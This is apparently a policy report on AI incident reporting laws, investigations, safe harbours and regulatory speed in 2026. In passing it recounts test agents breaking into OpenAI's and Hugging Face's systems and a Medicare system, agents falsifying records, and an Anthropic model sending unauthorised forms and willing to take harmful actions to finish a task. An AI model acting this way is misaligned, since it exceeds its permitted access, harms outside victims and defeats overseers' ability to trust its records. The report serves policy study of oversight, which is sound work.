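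State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He is not a neutral judge, since he was speaking about his own bill and running for Congress at the time. But OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has also called for strengthening SB 53.

**The EU.** OpenAI notified the EU, although it had two possible arguments for not doing so. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has occurred, and it may not cover models in testing. The second argument is weaker here because GPT-5.6 Sol was not just a laboratory model. The US government had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on July 8, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face.

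The FRONTIER Act's broader definition could have required a report before the breach. By July 6 OpenAI knew that agents had broken into its own repository. If that was a loss of control, the 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen on July 9, two days before the agents reached Hugging Face's live systems. Two days would probably have been too little time for an official to read the report and persuade OpenAI to stop the test, but writing it might have led someone at OpenAI to check whether the problem was over. Sidhu and colleagues list deciding where one incident ends and the next begins as an open problem, and a company that treated the events of July 4 and July 11 as a single incident could have waited to report.

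The bill applies less clearly to Anthropic. A model that sends a form it should not have sent is loosely out of its developer's control, but a company could reasonably argue that Congress did not mean this. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Anthropic has not published the training compute of Haiku 4.5. If the model is below the threshold, Anthropic would not have to report the false tip, however much trouble it caused.

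A report would not have gone directly to the organisation that needed it most in any of these cases. OpenAI would have written to officials in Sacramento, Brussels or Washington, who would then have had to warn Services Australia, the agency that had to repair the portal. Even a message sent to Services Australia's own inbox was delayed by a day and a half. A reporting system also needs a contact in each country who is on duty when reports arrive.

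### Is there other evidence of an effect?

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report said it was too early to judge how well such rules work. SB 53 had been in effect for only a month, and the European Commission could not yet enforce its rules for frontier models. More evidence is available now, but most of it concerns what companies have done voluntarily.

No official count of California's incident reports is public. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed by January 1, 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no annual report as filed so far. Because the definition of an incident is so narrow, even a count of zero would not be very informative. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held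 it, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Outsiders can check the published safety frameworks more easily. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI disputed that reading. The group could make a specific accusation because OpenAI had published its commitments and the law required it to keep them. No outsider could have made a similar accusation about the Medicare breach in August, because nobody outside OpenAI knew about it.

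California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and members of Congress have asked OpenAI for key records with little success. The process went further in the EU, where a company notified officials and they demanded more information. But the public had already heard about the breach from the two companies.

Companies have changed some practices. OpenAI shut down the research prototype and tightened its test systems, accepting that this would slow its research. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal tests. These changes are useful, but they followed embarrassing failures, and no reporting law required them.

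One company's disclosure may also have encouraged others. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had got into real computer systems during tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Meta has since disclosed incidents too. This fits Kolt and colleagues' argument that a company is more willing to report when its competitors do.

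California's officials have a case for leaving minor incidents out of mandatory reporting. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that lawmakers never meant SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies, and a small office could not handle that many reports. The most important incidents may also have become public without a duty to report them, but nobody can know that while others may remain secret. At least one incident from May stayed hidden until September, when Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website. The company had not disclosed it.

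Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. By that standard, the law has done poorly on incidents, since California learned about the best-known incident of 2026 from the news.

### Reporting near misses

GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) also count near misses as incidents and look for lessons in nine case studies of reporting in safety-critical industries.

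The airline industry learned the value of reporting near misses from a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an approach clearance. Investigators found that a United crew had made the same mistake some weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

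OpenAI's July 4 discovery was the same kind of warning. It concerned OpenAI's own systems, so it might have counted as a near miss for everyone else. Other developers test models in similar ways and would have had reason to check their own environments that week. Current rules did not require OpenAI to tell them, and GovAI notes that even the EU does not require developers to share such lessons routinely.

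The main difficulty is the number of events that would have to be reported. OpenAI searched billions of runs to find its past incidents. If one run in a million produced a near miss, a billion runs would produce 1,000. No government office could investigate them all, and a company that had to write up each one might stop looking for them. A workable rule would probably require a prompt report when a model escapes its test environment or enters a system without permission, and a periodic summary of less serious events.

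A reporting rule also can't help with an incident nobody has noticed. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took more than four months to find its model's first visa application. Automated monitors don't catch everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A rule would therefore need to require developers to search their records, as well as set a deadline for reporting what they find.

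### Who should investigate?

An incident report under SB 53 can be accurate and still explain very little, leaving someone to find the cause afterwards. The law requires the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

In American aviation that job belongs to the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the regulator. It can subpoena records and question witnesses, and it publishes its findings. It cannot punish anyone or order a change, and federal law keeps its conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages. Airlines and manufacturers can therefore help an investigation with less fear that its final report will be used against them in court. In 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Georgetown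 University research centre CSET, proposed a similar independent board for AI.

AI companies currently decide who investigates them and on what terms. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to events between June 26 and July 13, though it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the company had responded properly. They could explain a good deal about the agents' behaviour, but not why people at OpenAI continued after the warnings.

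Anthropic later gave METR broader terms for an investigation of Anthropic's own incidents. METR got eight weeks with an option to extend, records from outside the incident period, and permission for staff to share confidential information. Anthropic's own inquiry had already found that Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. METR may confirm this or find something worse. But Anthropic could have offered narrower terms, and any company that has an accident can still do so.

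GovAI proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix what went wrong, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Someone would then check that they had made the changes. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face did not know for at least five days whose agents had attacked it, and a victim with worse security might never have found out.

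### Safe harbour, and where the aviation comparison breaks down

GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences of what they report, to encourage early and candid reports. Anthropic might have welcomed such protection in October, when the White House responded to its report on the visa forms with a warning about delay.

Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details and passes the lessons on. NASA runs the system because pilots did not trust the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

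Copying this for AI would be harder in several ways:

- NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a detailed account of an escape would point to one of them even without a name.
- A pilot has a licence to lose, while a frontier developer has lawsuits, investors and competitors to worry about, and lawyers to help it use any immunity. The better equivalent of the pilot may be an engineer inside the company, who needs a confidential channel and protection from being fired.
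- Airliners carry crash-resistant recorders that store standard data. AI developers choose which records to keep, and at OpenAI the agents under investigation had falsified some of them.
- A published account of a faulty valve doesn't help anyone attack an aircraft. An account of how a model broke into a company might help someone do it again, so investigators would have to withhold details that other developers could use.

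A safe harbour could waive the regulator's fine for a company that reports promptly and completely, while leaving victims such as Hugging Face free to sue. It could also remove the protection from a company that hid evidence or ignored an earlier warning. Under those terms, OpenAI would have had good reason to report what it found on July 4. If it had not reported, it would have had much less protection for what happened a week later.

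## Are governments too slow for the pace of AI?

Governments can act on a frontier model within days, but they need a year or more to produce carefully drafted rules, and leading developers release new models every few months. How much this matters depends on the rule. A duty to report incidents can stay useful through many generations of models, while a review of one model loses much of its value once the developer replaces that model.

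### How long the rules took

The table counts from the first formal proposal. For the US review framework, which began as an executive order, it counts from the signing.

| Measure | Proposed | In force | First enforcement | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024; duties for general-purpose models from August 2025 | First formal requests for information, 24 August 2026 | 39 months to force, 64 to first enforcement |
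| Biden's reporting order | No public proposal | October 30, 2023 | Mandatory survey, by September 2024 | In force at once; under 11 months to the survey |
| Standing reporting rule under that order | September 11, 2024 | Never | None | Unfinished when Trump revoked the order four months later |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 1, 2026 | No penalty publicly known | 12 months to force |
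| FRONTIER Act | July 23, 2026 | Not passed | None | More than four months so far |
| US review framework | June 2, 2026 | July 31, 2026 | None, because it is voluntary | 59 days |

The EU's 64 months, by far the longest, exaggerate how long its frontier rules took. The Commission proposed the Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and the early drafts ignored general-purpose models. Negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold only in December 2023, and the duties attached to it began 20 months later. California's SB 53 dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster until July 2025. Senator Wiener then added the main reporting duties, and the governor signed them less than three months later. Legislators can evidently write rules for frontier models quickly when they already have a bill in progress and agree on what they want.

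A more immediate problem for the FRONTIER Act is that it will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before ending on January 3, 2027. If the next Congress reintroduced the same text and passed it on July 1, 2027, the government would have until late December 2027 to set up incident reporting, and large developers would have until July 2028 to publish their safety frameworks and hire auditors. The largest companies would not need an outside assessor until a year after the first assessor got its licence, which could easily be the end of 2028.

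### How fast the models change

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November, six months apart. In 2026 it announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by June 12, about nine weeks later. OpenAI took more than five months to go from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 in 2025. In 2026 it began the limited launch of GPT-5.6 on June 26, and by September AISI was reporting on GPT-6 Astra. These intervals are a rough guide, since companies choose which models count as a new generation and release smaller updates in between. Still, the White House took almost as long to design its review framework as Anthropic took to replace Mythos Preview.

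AISI's measure of hacking is the most useful measure of capability here. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the tasks become about six times as long in 12 months (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9), which is how long SB 53 took to come into force. By July 2028, when companies would publish their frameworks in the example above, the tasks would be about 16 times as long as in December 2026. The trend is too uncertain to rely on for that long, but even at half the speed the tasks would be four times as long.

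Legislatures cannot pass laws fast enough to cover each new model, and they don't have to, but the people who examine the models need to keep up with new releases. Otherwise their findings will always describe a model the company has already replaced.

### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a way to measure whether reviewers are keeping up. For every new generation of model, a developer would publish two numbers:

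- time to build, from the start of training until the model is ready for release;
- time to check, which is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review.

A separate, independent body would define what counts as a complete review before the review starts, so nobody could declare it finished early. The review should establish what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained. The paper avoids the phrase "time to understand" because researchers may never fully understand a model, but they can finish a defined review.

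Checking a model doesn't have to take less time than building it, and the point at which the two take equal time isn't a meaningful threshold. The paper focuses more on "review debt", which a developer builds up when it trains or deploys a new model before anyone has properly assessed the important uncertainties, incidents and new abilities found in the last one.

Suppose a developer builds a new model every four months and one team needs six months to check each one.

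| Model | Ready in month | Review starts | Review ends | Months from ready to reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Second | 8 | 10 | 16 | 8 |
| Third | 12 | 16 | 22 | 10 |
| Fourth | 16 | 22 | 28 | 12 |

The backlog grows by two months with each generation because checking a model takes two months longer than building one. When the team finishes checking the fourth model in month 28, the developer is completing its seventh.

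Such a delay can arise even inside one company, as when OpenAI took from May to July to understand what its agents' first unauthorised activity meant. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't treat those two months as typical. They want companies to record such intervals because nobody routinely does so now.

A company could easily manipulate the two numbers by starting to count the building time late or by defining the review so narrowly that it finishes in a week. AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would look like excellent progress on checking when compared with months of training. The paper therefore proposes that an independent supervisor record both times and keep the raw logs. Until there is one, companies would record the times themselves and publish their definitions. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions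 of this kind, so they have an interest in the idea. Still, publishing two dates and the scope of a review takes little work, and a government could use them to decide how many reviewers to hire.

### Clearing the backlog

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer announce in advance what must be complete before its next important step. This could include particular tests, a review of serious incidents, and a decision to resolve or openly accept each known uncertainty. Such a rule could delay training, but there are other ways to deal with the backlog. The next table applies several of them to the same developer.

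| Change | A new model every | Months from ready to reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 6, then 2 more each time |
| A second review team | 4 months | 6 |
| A review cut to three months | 4 months | 3 |
| A full review of every third model, three-month reviews of the others | 4 months | 4 to 6 |
| No new training until the review ends | 10 months | 6 |
| Training may continue, but the next model can't be finished before the review ends | 6 months | 6 |

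A second team stops the queue from growing, because each team then gets a new model only every eight months. But each review still ends two months after the next model is ready. Faster building would also require more teams, and there are few qualified people to hire. If AI helped the developer build a model in two months, keeping up would take three teams.

Cutting the review to three months may only hide the unfinished work, though it looks like the easiest solution. If the team drops its tests for sabotage, nobody has assessed that risk, even if the report is on time. A better compromise is to review every third model in full and give the other two three-month reviews. The three reviews then take 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 months, as long as it takes to build three models. A model with a big jump in ability might get only the short review, so a surprising result should trigger a full one.

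Making training wait gives the reviewers the most certainty, but the developer would finish four models in 40 months instead of ten, and a competitor without the rule would pull far ahead. For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues would make a pause binding only once a set number of companies had signed up. The milder version in the last row allows seven models in the same period. It might be easier to agree on, but it still lets a company train new models that build on problems its reviewers haven't found yet.

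No government imposes any of these rules. The closest is the American review, which lasts 30 days however much there is to check.

### Where the delays come from

More than a third of the EU's 64 months was deliberate rather than the result of slow officials. The Act gave developers of general-purpose models a year to prepare after it came into force, then a second year in which they had duties but the Commission could not enforce them. The AI Office sent its first requests three weeks after that second year ended. The first year is easy to defend because companies had to build new processes, but the second is harder to defend. If enforcement had started a year earlier, the Commission would have had its powers 11 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed other parts of the Act, and British ministers have been postponing their bill since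 2024.

Drafting a rule takes time even when everyone wants one. The Commerce Department needed more than ten months after Biden's order to publish its proposal for quarterly reports, and then had to collect and consider public comments. Comments help because outsiders find mistakes. Working harder can't eliminate all of the delay because, as Ziosi and colleagues explain, the technology is changing too quickly for scientists to settle on methods that a rule could require.

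Lobbying has often changed the content of rules more than their timing. CSIS finds that the most ambitious state proposals failed while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and a year later signed SB 53, which dropped the requirement that companies be able to shut a model down. If the reported calls from industry figures stopped Trump from signing his order in May, they delayed it by 12 days and reduced the government's review time by 60 days.

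Staff shortages matter more after a law is in force. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). National governments are further behind. Only eight member states had named a contact point for market supervision by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to the Chinese financial news service Yicai, citing the European Parliament's research service. Those offices deal mainly with high-risk uses such as hiring, so their lateness doesn't stop the AI Office from questioning a frontier developer. The AI Office's own shortage will matter later, when it has to check whether the developer's answers are true.

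The main obstacle in Congress is disagreement. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that no AI safety bill had enough support to pass. House Speaker Mike Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar but didn't know whether it would advance. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed displacing state laws with a weak federal standard. Leaders who decline to pass a law because they think the companies should regulate themselves are not being slow, and more staff or a faster procedure would not settle these disagreements.

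### Acting in haste

The United States acted both too slowly and too hastily on frontier AI, even though the evidence dilemma between acting too early and acting too late suggests that a slow government at least avoids rushed mistakes. Congress passed no law on frontier models after 2023, so officials had to improvise. In June 2026 they imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos, and in October they demanded incident reports without defining an incident.

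The Institute for Law & AI argued that the Fable case showed the need for a federal system that is transparent, lawful and democratically legitimate. It called the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had just released in draft, the best attempt so far, but said Congress should not pass the bill as written.

A threshold set in a hurry can last a long time. Biden's order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, to apply until the Commerce Department defined something better, but the department never did. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have since adopted the same number, and the FRONTIER Act would write it into federal law, even though training has become more efficient since the order.

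The FRONTIER Act shows signs of hasty drafting. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to "subsection (l)" for the amount of computing power, but the definitions are numbered and include no subsection (l). The drafters apparently switched from letters to numbers without updating the cross-references. A court could probably infer that the reference means the twelfth definition, and Congress can easily fix the error.

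Yet the quick revision of the June draft also improved the bill, for instance by shortening the deadline for incident reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, supports that change given the events of the week. Charlie Bullock, whose institute had wanted the June draft stopped, praised the July version.

The case for governments moving quickly is much stronger for reporting duties than for powers over release, because mistakes in reporting rules do less harm. Companies waste some hours on paperwork until someone corrects a badly written reporting rule, whereas a badly written order to stop a model can cut off every customer overnight, as happened with Fable and Mythos. In 2026 the federal government took roughly the opposite approach, stopping two models in June and asking for incident reports four months later.

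### Making rules that keep up

Legislators can let officials change a threshold without passing a new law, but this helps little if officials don't use the power, as the European Commission's hesitation over its own threshold shows. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years, and any change would take at least another 180 days. The Under Secretary would have to consider advances in efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the bill allows only increases. Officials should be able to lower thresholds as well as raise them. They also need a quicker way to cover a single dangerous model, like the EU's power to designate one below the threshold.

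A law can attach its duties to the developer instead of each model. This handles rapid releases well, because a company that already has auditors and a reporting office doesn't have to set them up again for each new model. The FRONTIER Act does this in part, with duties that depend on a company's revenue and spending over the past three years. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover the whole company, because a model's risks depend partly on the computers it runs on and the people who make decisions about it. But an audit of the company can't show what a new model can do, so someone still has to test the models. The bill's company duties also begin only if the company trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, so they still depend on the old compute threshold.

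Congress can **delegate rulemaking** by setting the goals and leaving an agency to write the details. Representative Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would even let the Commerce Secretary decide which models it covers, within 180 days. The FRONTIER Act would give its new office the same 180 days to write three sets of rules, with public comment on each. That looks optimistic, since Commerce hadn't finished one set more than 14 months after Biden's order. An agency acting under a statute would keep its authority when a new president took office. But it would still need clear instructions from Congress, because American courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws after a 2024 Supreme Court ruling.

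One of the bill's better ideas is to make the outside assessors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), responsible for some of the updating. To get a licence, an IVO must explain how its tests will keep pace with new models, and it loses the licence if "evolution of technology renders the IVO's methods obsolete". This could keep the tests current without new rules each year, provided the Under Secretary has staff who can recognise an obsolete test.

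**Emergency powers.** A temporary order lets officials act before they have all the evidence and requires them to review the decision soon afterwards. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would last up to 45 days, long enough for the 20 business days of outside testing that Europe's Code of Practice recommends. To keep a model off the market for a six-month review, the Secretary would have to replace the provisional order with a final one lasting 90 days, then make a new finding after a total of 135 days. These requirements are a reasonable limit on mistaken orders. But officials can use emergency powers in time only if they learn of the danger early enough, and without good reporting they may first learn of it from the news.

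Governments can save months by starting oversight before a model is finished. In the EU, a developer's duty to notify the Commission often applies while the model is still in training. The FRONTIER Act would cover companies that have only begun to train a frontier model, but it wouldn't require a transparency report until release.

In the earlier example, reviewers could start two months before the model is ready, using unfinished versions. A single team would still fall behind, because it would have six months of work for every four months of building. With two teams, each review would end as the next model was ready. The developer would know what was wrong with one model before it released another, without slowing down. But the teams would need some extra time to repeat tests, because the last stages of training can change how a model behaves.
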